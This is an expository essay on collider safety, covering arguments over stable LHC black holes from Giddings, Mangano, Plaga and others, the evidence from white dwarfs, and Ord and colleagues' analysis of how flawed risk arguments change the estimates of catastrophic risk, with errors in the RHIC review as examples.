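Because of the velocity gap, the Earth's survival is weak evidence against stable black holes without an electric charge. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked for better evidence, and LSAG's report drew on their results. Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 forecasts, and Mangano was a CERN physicist and a member of LSAG.

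In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that microscopic black holes should decay almost at once. If the black holes did not decay, they should keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, and both still exist. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

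### Why black holes should decay

Hawking's original derivation traces the radiation back to the edge of the black hole, where the frequencies become so high that the theory he used no longer applies. Giddings and Mangano accepted this weakness but pointed to later derivations that avoid it. In some of them, physicists change the assumed laws at very short distances and still predict the radiation. In an analogous case, part of a fluid flows faster than sound, so sound waves cannot escape from it, and the equations predict an acoustic version of Hawking radiation.

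A more general argument does not depend on Hawking's work. In quantum theory, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. The electron is stable, for example, because no lighter particle could carry away its charge. Ordinary particles could carry away all the conserved properties of a black hole made from two quarks, so it should decay. If gravity becomes strong at about 1 TeV, the natural time scale for this is around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Ellis and colleagues also argued that if quarks can combine into a black hole, the black hole can turn back into quarks. Standard quantum physics ties the rate of decay to the rate of production, so if the LHC made black holes easily, they would also decay quickly.

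In 2004, Unruh and Schützhold questioned the derivation of Hawking radiation and built a speculative model in which the radiation might not occur. By 2007, Unruh thought that "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right". Giddings and Mangano quoted this line from the abstract of a talk. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, quoted more of the same abstract, in which Unruh also called the derivation "nonsense". The two remarks are compatible, since a bad proof can have a true conclusion, but they leave some room for doubt about the details of the decay.

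Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, went further in 2008 and argued that black holes do not radiate at all. By a distant observer's clock, light takes forever to reach the edge of a black hole. Rössler concluded that the distance to the edge is itself infinite, that Hawking radiation therefore cannot escape, and that a black hole from the LHC might consume the Earth within years. The physicists Hermann Nicolai and Domenico Giulini replied that he had misunderstood general relativity. He had only rewritten the standard description of a black hole in a different coordinate, which cannot change what happens there. The measured distance to the edge is finite, and an object falling in reaches it in a finite time by its own clock. Rössler's forecast also conflicts with the evidence from dense stars, which holds even if black holes do not radiate.

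### Why a stable black hole should keep its charge

Quarks carry electric charge, so most black holes made from them would be charged at first. A charged particle loses energy to the electrons and nuclei it passes, at a well-understood rate that does not depend on what the particle is made of. Giddings and Mangano scaled up the measured rate for muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. They found that the Earth would stop a fast black hole with one unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop even ones heavier than 100 TeV. According to Ellis and colleagues, billions of charged black holes would have accumulated in the Earth and the Sun by now if the LHC could make them.

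But a black hole might lose its charge. Its electric field could be strong enough to create pairs of oppositely charged particles from the vacuum, an effect called the Schwinger mechanism. The particle with the charge opposite to the black hole's would fall in and cancel the black hole's charge. However, this effect rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so anyone who assumes the radiation fails has little reason to assume the discharge still works. Ellis and colleagues added that a black hole crossing the Earth would absorb protons and neutrons more readily than electrons, because electrons are lighter, so it would become positively charged even if it started out neutral.

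The argument from charge is a good backup, because whatever stopped black holes from decaying would probably also keep them charged. Giddings and Mangano did not consider the argument conclusive. The Schwinger mechanism operates in the field outside a black hole, whereas Hawking radiation depends on what happens across its edge, so some unknown effect at the edge might prevent the radiation without preventing the discharge. They knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly rule it out.

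### How fast a black hole would grow inside the Earth

For their remaining argument, Giddings and Mangano assumed that the LHC makes black holes that never decay and carry no charge. Most would still move too fast for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The highest trapping probability they calculated was about one in 700. They then asked what would happen to a black hole that did settle inside the Earth.

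Its mass would grow at the rate

dM/dt = πr²ρv

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the speed at which the black hole and the matter move relative to each other, and r is the capture radius, the distance from which the black hole can pull matter in. At first, r depends on whether the black hole's gravity can overcome the electrical forces that hold a nucleus in place. With extra dimensions, gravity is so strong at short range that r is much larger than the black hole itself. Once r exceeds the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, many atoms fall in together, and growth depends on how quickly the surrounding material can flow inwards. Giddings and Mangano treated the Earth's interior as a fluid without friction, which exaggerates the growth.

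More dimensions make the Earth much safer. If there are many extra dimensions, each can be very small and still weaken gravity to the strength we observe. Once the capture radius outgrows them, the black hole attracts matter only with ordinary gravity, and its growth slows enormously. The table shows the results, counting time as a dimension, so six dimensions means the familiar four plus two extra ones. The sizes of the extra dimensions are based on gravity becoming strong at 1 TeV.

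| Dimensions, including time | Size of the extra dimensions | Shortest growth time in the Earth | Time to destroy a dense star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongly curved) | up to about 0.02 mm | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years at most |
| 6 | 0.5 mm | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years at most |
| 7 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ m | 6 billion years | up to 80 million years |
| 8 to 11 | 10⁻¹¹ m or less | about 100 billion years | up to about 10 million years |

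With eight or more dimensions, the extra ones are smaller than an atom, so ordinary gravity takes over while the black hole is still microscopic. After about 100 billion years, the black hole would weigh around 100,000 tonnes. With seven dimensions, the shortest growth time is 6.4 billion years if gravity becomes strong at 1 TeV, and 94 billion years if it becomes strong at 5 TeV. All of these times are longer than the roughly five billion years the Sun has left as a normal star.

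Five dimensions are a special case because a single flat extra dimension would have to be millions of kilometres across, which observation rules out. Physicists can instead assume that the extra dimension is strongly curved, or "warped", which confines the strong gravity to short distances. In the most extreme version that experiments allowed at the time, a black hole would grow to a tenth of a gram in about five thousandths of a second. Its growth would then slow abruptly, and it would take hundreds of thousands of years to threaten the planet.

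Johnson gives growth times of about 300,000 years in five dimensions and six billion in seven. Both figures match the paper, but Johnson omits the six-dimensional case, for which the shortest time is only tens of thousands of years. All of these times are lower limits because the calculation assumes the fastest growth at every uncertain step.

Later measurements have made the six-dimensional case less alarming. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, cite tests of gravity that limit the extra dimensions to 0.037 millimetres, and LHC searches that put the energy at which gravity becomes strong above 3.5 TeV. The growth time in six dimensions increases with the square of that energy. The LHC searches look for energy carried off by gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, so their results do not depend on black holes decaying.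 Sokolov and Pshirkov put the minimum growth time in five and six dimensions at between 100,000 and a million years.

### Why white dwarfs carry the argument

Giddings and Mangano described growth times of this order as "too short to provide comfortable constraints". For five and six dimensions, they needed evidence that stable, neutral black holes do not exist. They found it in white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which have roughly the mass of the Sun and the volume of the Earth.

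A fast, neutral black hole slows down by swallowing matter and by deflecting particles with its gravity, so how much it slows depends on how much matter lies in its path. A line through the centre of the Earth passes through about 10¹⁰ grams of matter per square centimetre. A line through a white dwarf with the Sun's mass passes through 13 × 10¹⁵, more than a million times as much. Stopping a 14 TeV black hole, the heaviest that the LHC could conceivably make, takes 0.7 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre in five dimensions, 6.5 × 10¹⁵ in six and 20 × 10¹⁵ in seven. A white dwarf of one solar mass is therefore enough for five or six dimensions. Seven dimensions require about 1.1 solar masses, and with eight even a very heavy white dwarf might not stop the heaviest black holes.

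If the LHC could make black holes, cosmic rays would make many of them on a white dwarf. Iron nuclei would make far fewer than protons, so Giddings and Mangano considered the extreme case in which all the relevant cosmic rays are iron. In five dimensions, a white dwarf would still produce about 7,000 black holes of at least 14 TeV every million years, compared with about 2 million if the cosmic rays were all protons. Some would pass too close to the star's edge to stop, but the star would still trap more than 5,000 within ten million years.

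Once inside a white dwarf, a black hole would grow much faster than in the Earth, because the matter is much denser. Giddings and Mangano found that when ordinary gravity controls the growth, it takes about 19,000 times longer in the Earth than in a white dwarf. A black hole that could consume the Earth in 300,000 years would consume a white dwarf within decades. They conservatively assumed the slowest plausible growth in the white dwarf and the fastest in the Earth.

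The argument also covers theories with more complicated extra dimensions. The outcome depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole in the Earth would need billions of years to grow. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the white dwarfs. The two ranges overlap, so every case falls under at least one.

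The stars needed about the Sun's mass or more to stop the black holes, and they had to be old enough for black holes to have had time to form and destroy them. They also needed magnetic fields below a few hundred thousand gauss (the Earth's is about half a gauss), because a stronger field would make charged cosmic rays radiate away much of their energy before they reached the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, with masses between 0.97 and 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

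Eight stars are a small sample, and astronomers disagreed about the mass of the oldest one. This hardly matters in five or six dimensions, where even the youngest star has lasted more than 10,000 times as long as a black hole would take to destroy it. In seven dimensions, a black hole might take 80 million years to destroy a white dwarf, and several of the eight are only a little older than that. But it would take at least six billion years to destroy the Earth, so the case for the Earth's safety in seven dimensions does not depend on those stars.

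### Why neutron stars help less

Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and would stop almost any black hole. A black hole would then destroy the star quickly, in less than about 50 years if there are up to seven dimensions and in about 10 million years at most if there are eleven. Neutron stars would be ideal evidence if cosmic rays could reach them with enough energy, but the weakest magnetic fields known on neutron stars are around 10⁸ gauss. In such a field, a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis would keep at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts, only just enough to produce a collision as energetic as the LHC's. The most useful cosmic rays have about 30 times that energy.

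Giddings and Mangano suggested two ways around neutron stars' magnetic fields. One relies on the many neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays could hit the companion and make neutral black holes, some of which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. The companion fills only a small part of the neutron star's sky, so a billion years in such a system would equal about two million years of full exposure. If 10% of the cosmic rays were protons, this would produce around ten of the heaviest black holes in eight dimensions, which would be enough to destroy the star, but only by a small margin.

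The other way is through neutrinos, which pass through magnetic fields because they have no charge. Theory predicts that very energetic cosmic rays produce them in space, and even a cautious estimate gives thousands of black holes per neutron star every million years. But as of 2008, nobody had detected neutrinos of the required energy. In some theories, neutrinos and quarks also occupy different places in the extra dimensions and so interact too weakly to make black holes. Giddings and Mangano thought the neutrino argument was good but not certain. They needed neutron stars mainly as additional evidence of safety if there are eight or more dimensions, in which case black holes would already grow too slowly to endanger the Earth.

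### Plaga's "residual risk"

Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but not their assumptions. They had considered black holes that radiate normally and ones that do not radiate at all. Plaga considered one that radiates very weakly while it is small and more strongly as it grows. He took this idea from a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, which keeps the total energy fixed instead of treating the black hole as an object with a steady temperature.

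In his example, the black hole would live for about two seconds if left alone, but inside the Earth it would reach half a kilogram within about two thousandths of a second. At around one kilogram, its radiation would push back incoming matter strongly enough to stop it growing. It would then turn everything it swallowed into radiation, with a power of 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. Near the surface, this would be like a large thermonuclear explosion every second.

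White dwarfs would provide no evidence against such an object. Plaga calculated that in a white dwarf it would emit about one ten-thousandth of the energy the star loses by cooling, so astronomers would not notice it. He also calculated that it would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. He concluded that there was "a definite residual risk" and suggested that CERN raise the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two, check for danger at each step, and stop the machine if a long-lived black hole appeared. He also objected to the plan to record only one in ten million collisions.

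Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within weeks that the radiated power in Plaga's scenario was too high by a factor of 10²³. The standard power of Hawking radiation depends on a black hole's radius, and at Plaga's radius of 10⁻⁷ metres it is about a tenth of a microwatt. They traced the error to a formula that relates mass to radius in ordinary gravity. Under that formula, a black hole of this mass would be many orders of magnitude smaller than the one Plaga described. His scenario therefore required far more radiation than Hawking predicted, although it began by assuming there was less.

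In a revised version of his paper, Plaga answered that he had used the formula only to set the scale of a different one, following Casadio and Harms. This does not remove the difficulty, because the large power comes from that scale. He set it by giving a 190-tonne black hole the output it would have under ordinary gravity, where its radius would be about 3 × 10⁻²² metres, but in his scenario the radius is about 10⁻⁷ metres. The objection seems to defeat this example, though it does not show that every kind of weakly radiating black hole is harmless.

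Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009) also examined the danger in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*. They simulated black holes of about 11 TeV using the same general model and argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga explains that the result depends on a critical mass that the theory does not fix. If this mass is below about 10,000 kilograms, the black hole decays before it can start to swallow whole atoms, but if it is above about 13,000 kilograms, the black hole can grow out of control.

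The critical mass depends in turn on the distance over which the extra dimension curves. Casadio, Fabi and Harms used one micrometre as an example, which gives a critical mass of about 100 kilograms. Plaga calculated that the danger begins at about 15 micrometres, while the experiments of the time allowed up to 44. He complained that they had called the larger masses unreasonable without giving a good reason. His objection about the range of the parameter was reasonable, and the newer limit that Sokolov and Pshirkov cite, 37 micrometres, is still above 15. But the disagreement concerns one parameter of a speculative model, and the model matters only if extra dimensions exist and gravity becomes strong at energies the LHC can reach.

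Plaga's other objection was simpler, and Giddings and Mangano did not address it in their reply. They had assumed that black holes are at least three times as heavy as the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Their equations are unreliable below that mass, but Plaga pointed out that lighter black holes might still form and might interact so weakly that they escape from white dwarfs. Park (2008), in *Black Holes at the LHC: Progress since 2002*, endorsed the evidence from dense stars but described the final, lightest stage of a black hole's life as "extremely poorly understood".

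Giddings and Mangano gave part of an answer in the original paper. They noted that if a black hole's gravity can capture matter inside the Earth, it should also capture and deflect matter inside a star. This makes it harder to imagine a black hole that is dangerous in the Earth but harmless in a star. It does not quite rule one out, because a fast black hole in a star loses speed mainly in very close encounters, whereas a slow one in the Earth can pull in matter from much farther away. The argument therefore leaves a gap, but only for a black hole that is light, stable and neutral, passes through white dwarfs, and still grows quickly in the Earth.

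### What cosmic rays are made of

Giddings and Mangano wrote when physicists still expected many of the most energetic cosmic rays to be protons. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has since found that cosmic rays become heavier on average as their energy rises above about 2 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, and that few protons remain at the highest energies. Heavier nuclei make fewer black holes, so the finding reduces the number that should have formed on stars.

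The evidence from white dwarfs still holds, because Giddings and Mangano had already calculated the result for cosmic rays of pure iron, which is heavier than the mixture Auger observes. Even with pure iron, thousands of black holes would accumulate in each star. The argument from neutron stars and their companions is weaker than it was, because it depends on a reasonable share of cosmic rays being protons.

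Neutrinos may make up for some of this. In 2023 KM3NeT, a detector on the floor of the Mediterranean, recorded a neutrino with an estimated energy of about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ electronvolts. When such a neutrino hits a proton at rest, the collision energy is about 20 TeV, higher than the LHC's. A single event shows that these neutrinos exist but not how common they are.

### A collider seven times as powerful

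The same argument leaves a larger gap for the next generation of colliders. CERN has studied a Future Circular Collider that could eventually reach 100 TeV, and Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the safety analysis for that energy. They again assumed that black holes never decay, but they improved the estimate of how many the Earth would trap and found that the earlier method could miss up to half.

Charged black holes were ruled out. If all cosmic rays were protons, a white dwarf would have stopped more than 66,000 black holes in a billion years, even in the least favourable case the collider could reach. For it to have stopped at least one, only about 15 in every million cosmic rays would need to be protons, and the real proportion is much higher.

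Heavier and faster black holes are harder to stop, so white dwarfs provide less evidence as the collision energy rises. For neutral black holes, Sokolov and Pshirkov concentrated on six dimensions and found that a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses would have trapped at least one black hole in a billion years only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV. The collider could make black holes if gravity becomes strong at any energy up to about 14 TeV, so white dwarfs do not cover the range from 7.3 to about 14 TeV.

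Better measurements of cosmic rays would hardly change the limit from white dwarfs. If every cosmic ray were a proton, the limit would rise only from 7.3 to 7.4 TeV. Protons make more black holes than heavier nuclei, but those black holes move faster, so fewer stop. The limit from neutron stars depends much more on the proportion of protons, ranging from 4.1 TeV if 10% of cosmic rays are protons to 5.4 TeV if all of them are. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggested that measuring a flux of very energetic neutrinos could close the gap, as could finding old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of our galaxy, where cosmic rays have more matter to hit.

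In the range that remains open, where gravity becomes strong at an energy above 7.3 TeV, a trapped black hole would need at least two million years to consume the Earth, because growth in six dimensions slows with the square of that energy. That is much shorter than the Earth's natural lifetime, which was the standard Giddings and Mangano had set for the LHC.

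## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The risk bounds and growth times that physicists calculated for colliders hold only if the reasoning behind them is right. In 2008, Ord and two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded that when the calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter far more than the calculated risk itself.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

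Suppose physicists write a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument in the report is sound. No argument can fully allow for its own failure, so a reader who wants the overall chance has to add that possibility separately:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X means that the catastrophe occurs, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it has a flaw serious enough that its conclusion no longer follows. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the figure in the report, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument has such a flaw.

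In their worked example, Ord and colleagues supposed that the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of failing. They also supposed that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The overall chance is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. More precise physics would not help much either. If the physicists refined their figure to one in a trillion, or showed that the catastrophe was impossible under their theory, the overall chance would still be about one in a million.

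The correction matters only when the reported probability is small and the stakes are high. Suppose that argument failure adds one chance in 100,000. This raises a reported risk of 10% to 10.001%, which barely changes it, but doubles a reported risk of 0.001%. The stakes matter because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths, while the same extra chance of a house fire is hardly worth attention.

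When the reported risk is already close to zero, nearly any other value is higher, so doubt about the safety argument mostly raises the estimate, though in general it could also lower it. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do so, which makes it just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil would be fatal, and the two risks cancel. That reply works for the pencil but helps less with a collider, because physicists had described possible mechanisms for a catastrophe in their own journals.

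The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in the example then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

People can sometimes know a very small probability. Lottery operators rely on probabilities below one in a million, but lotteries hold repeated draws, so a mistake in the odds would eventually show up in the results. Nobody can check the probability of a global catastrophe that way.

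### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually divide their uncertainty into two kinds: doubt about which model to use and doubt about the values to put into it. Ord and colleagues thought this left out mistakes that people make without knowing it. They proposed asking whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model that applies it to the case is adequate (M), and whether the calculation is correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most engineering, for instance, but not for the orbits of electrons. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

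P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The formula assumes that an error in the calculation is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. The chance that the argument fails depends mostly on its least reliable part. If the theory has a 99.99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 1.1% chance of failing, nearly all of it from the calculation.

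Each part has failed in the past:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat out of the Earth to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His physics had no place for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.
- **Model.** On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.
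- **Calculation.** In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Programmers also found a bug in a standard search routine of the Java language after nine years. It had gone unnoticed because it appeared only when the routine searched very large lists.

Castle Bravo is the closest parallel to a collider, because the people who got it wrong were physicists who knew how dangerous a mistake could be. Kelvin's case shows that the usual remedy, choosing the worst plausible value at every step, can still give the wrong answer if the theory is inadequate. He gave a range of ages for the Earth to allow for uncertainty about temperatures and rocks, but the range could not account for a source of heat that his theory left out.

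### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(¬A) roughly, Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientists and other careful people make mistakes. One source was retractions, the papers that journals withdraw after publication. About 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had been retracted. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest error accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002.

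Ord and colleagues used hospital drug errors to estimate how often people get simple arithmetic wrong, because hospital staff have strong reasons to get doses right. Studies found drug errors in between 1.2% and 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those errors involved the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested an error rate of one in a thousand for each simple calculation. They also cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

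Small error rates add up in a long argument. By their count, the supernova bound on strangelets at RHIC takes about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

The bound was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC's ten years, so the chance of a mistake, at about 0.3%, is roughly 150,000 times larger than the bound. At the hospital-based rate of one error per thousand steps, the chance of a mistake would be about 3%.

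These figures all date from 2008 or earlier, and most come from medicine, so they may not apply well to physics today. Ord and colleagues accepted that error rates might be lower in the hard sciences. A collider safety report also gets far more attention than an ordinary paper, and several people usually check the calculations. But journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, so the retraction rate probably understates how often papers contain serious flaws.

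The more important problem is that the 0.3% is the chance of some mistake, not the chance that the argument fails, and most mistakes are harmless. Many steps in the supernova argument just multiply one quantity by another. If the physicists had got one of those quantities wrong by a factor of ten, the bound would have risen from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the argument would still have worked. Only a few steps could make the argument fail if they were wrong, such as the assumption that a strangelet lasts long enough in space to end up in a star.

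Even so, if a single critical step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, that chance would be 5,000 times larger than the bound. To accept the bound as stated, a reader would need to be more than 99.999998% sure that all the critical steps are correct. Physicists do not normally work to that standard. Kent noted in 2000 that researchers often dismiss a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being right, and that science would slow down if they didn't. But he considered even a one in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the Earth.

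The history of collider safety arguments may be the best evidence of how reliable they are. Within a decade, critics had found quite different kinds of problems in them.

### The puzzle of our own survival

Ord and colleagues took their main example of a flawed collider argument from Tegmark and Bostrom. The 1999 review of RHIC used our survival as evidence that cosmic rays do not trigger vacuum decay, but observers would find themselves on an intact planet no matter how common such disasters were. Tegmark and Bostrom published this objection in 2005, five years after RHIC started running.

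Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument by using the date of the Earth's formation. If catastrophes strike at random and the average wait is τ, a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early. They combined this with a model of when habitable planets form to calculate how likely an observer's planet is to form as late as the Earth did. The chance is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion.

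They rounded the last figure to one catastrophe per billion years. Drawing on the RHIC review, they assumed that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which limits the risk from accelerators to 10⁻¹² a year. Over ten years that is 10⁻¹¹, compared with the 2 × 10⁻²⁶ that Jaffe and colleagues had given for vacuum decay from gold collisions. The corrected bound is still very small, but it is about 500 trillion times higher, partly because the ratio of 1,000 was deliberately cautious.

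The correction needed correcting too. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked three physicists, including Kent, for finding loopholes in the first version of their paper.

More recent work suggests there may have been no gap to repair. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argued that past survival is good evidence of low risk. (The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers.) He criticized a simple model used in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) and in later work. In this model, a catastrophe has some chance of occurring and humanity has some chance of surviving it. The model seems to show that survivors underestimate the danger.

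Suppose a giant volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each generation, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. In histories where life survives, eruptions will have occurred in only about 1 generation in 11. Survivors who find that rate in the geological record may not be justified in multiplying it by 5.5 to get the true one.

Thomas accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. If eruptions were that common, life would have only a 55% chance of surviving each generation, and about a 10⁻²⁶ chance of surviving a hundred. If the true rate were 1 in 11, the chance of surviving a hundred generations would be about 2 in 10,000. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate. When survivors take this into account, the two effects cancel, and their best estimate is the rate they observe.

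People who defend the selection effect often compare it to fishing with a wide-meshed net, which catches no small fish even if the pond is full of them. Thomas pointed out that the comparison depends on how the net was chosen. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is evidence that there are no small ones. He also imagined a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. Nobody would object if she used the planet's long survival as evidence, because her existence never depended on it. A human with the same records has essentially the same evidence, and it is hard to see why being human should change what the evidence shows.

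For vacuum decay, this means we can use the whole 13.7 billion years our region has survived. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, which falls below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's corresponding limit was 2.5 billion years. If Thomas is right, their correction made the bound weaker than it needed to be.

The question isn't settled. Thomas acknowledged that his result depends on a disputed principle about how to reason when a chance event affects how many observers exist. But others have criticised the selection effect on other grounds. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a forum post that uses the LHC as an example, argues against it even under the self-sampling assumption, which says to reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*,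 argued that corrections for selection apply to anything that someone might have sampled unevenly, so observers need no special method. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, questioned whether the phrase "our presence as observers" has a single meaning.

Thomas makes a persuasive case, particularly with the Martian example. If it holds up, the critics were wrong about the flaw that Ord and colleagues called "demonstrated", and the RHIC review was right to count our survival as evidence. That would weaken Ord and colleagues' best example from physics, but it would also be another case of able researchers publishing a mistaken argument about catastrophic risk.

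### A suspected slip in an exponent

The RHIC review had another problem, which is easier to assess. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues derived three bounds on the chance of a strangelet disaster from the survival of the Moon. The weakest was about 1 in 10,000, and they wrote that it still left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

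Kent found it hard to believe that anyone would call such a risk comfortable, and in 2015 he guessed at the reviewers' reasoning. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance that the Moon would survive an expected 10,000 strangelets is e^(−10,000), which has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Since the Moon is still there, RHIC would have looked overwhelmingly safe to the reviewers.

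But that reasoning only rules out a nearly certain disaster. To show that RHIC is safe, the reviewers also had to rule out an unlikely one. If the chance of disaster is 10,000 times smaller, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls from 10,000 to 1, and the Moon's chance of survival rises from e^(−10,000) to e^(−1), or 37%.

| Chance of disaster at RHIC | Expected dangerous strangelets on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
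|---|---|---|
| nearly certain | 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is therefore excellent evidence against a risk of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Kent suspected that the reviewers had thought e^(−10,000) was too small for any realistic adjustment to matter, and had overlooked that the adjustment applies to the exponent.

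This explanation is only a guess, but similar statements appear elsewhere in the early papers. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the supernova bound was 10⁸ times lower than safety required. Kent pointed out that a bound 10⁸ times higher would have allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who had derived the supernova bound, wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the expected number of disasters over that period would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

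After Kent criticised these passages, Jaffe and colleagues removed them. They also improved their bounds by a factor of ten and said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version in April 2003.

The bounds followed from the assumptions, but the physicists misjudged what the bounds meant for safety. This mistake is not clearly one of theory, model or calculation. It shows that an argument can be technically correct up to its conclusion and still mislead the people who have to act on it.

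### A black hole estimate and its assumptions

The 1999 argument against black holes was much shorter than the strangelet argument. Jaffe and colleagues measured how close a collision comes to forming a black hole with the ratio

k = 2GM/(Rc²)

where M is the mass equivalent of the collision's energy and R is the size of the region that contains it. A black hole forms when k reaches 1. They took the energy to be 10 TeV and the region to be 10⁻¹⁷ metres across, and reported that k was 10⁻²².

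The short argument contains an arithmetic error. Under ordinary gravity, the black hole radius for 10 TeV is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres. Dividing that by 10⁻¹⁷ metres gives 3 × 10⁻³³, so the published figure is too large by a factor of tens of billions. The error makes black holes look easier to produce than the formula implies, so it does not weaken the conclusion. But it shows that physicists can make a very large error in a one-line calculation in a prominent safety review.

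The formula's assumption that space has three dimensions mattered far more, and the 2001 papers on extra dimensions put it in question. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that this development also undermined the reasons Frank Wilczek had given in *Scientific American* for dismissing the risk of black holes. In Ord and colleagues' scheme, this was a possible failure of theory, which nobody could have found by checking the arithmetic.

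Even a critic of the RHIC review had missed the possibility that gravity changes at short distances. According to Johnson, the physicist Francesco Calogero was very concerned about strangelets but thought that "simple, hence quite reliable" calculations ruled out black holes. A simple calculation leaves less room for slips, but it doesn't protect against an error in the underlying theory. The very small result may also have encouraged too much confidence, because a margin of 10²² looks large enough to absorb any error. The whole margin can disappear if gravity does change at short distances.

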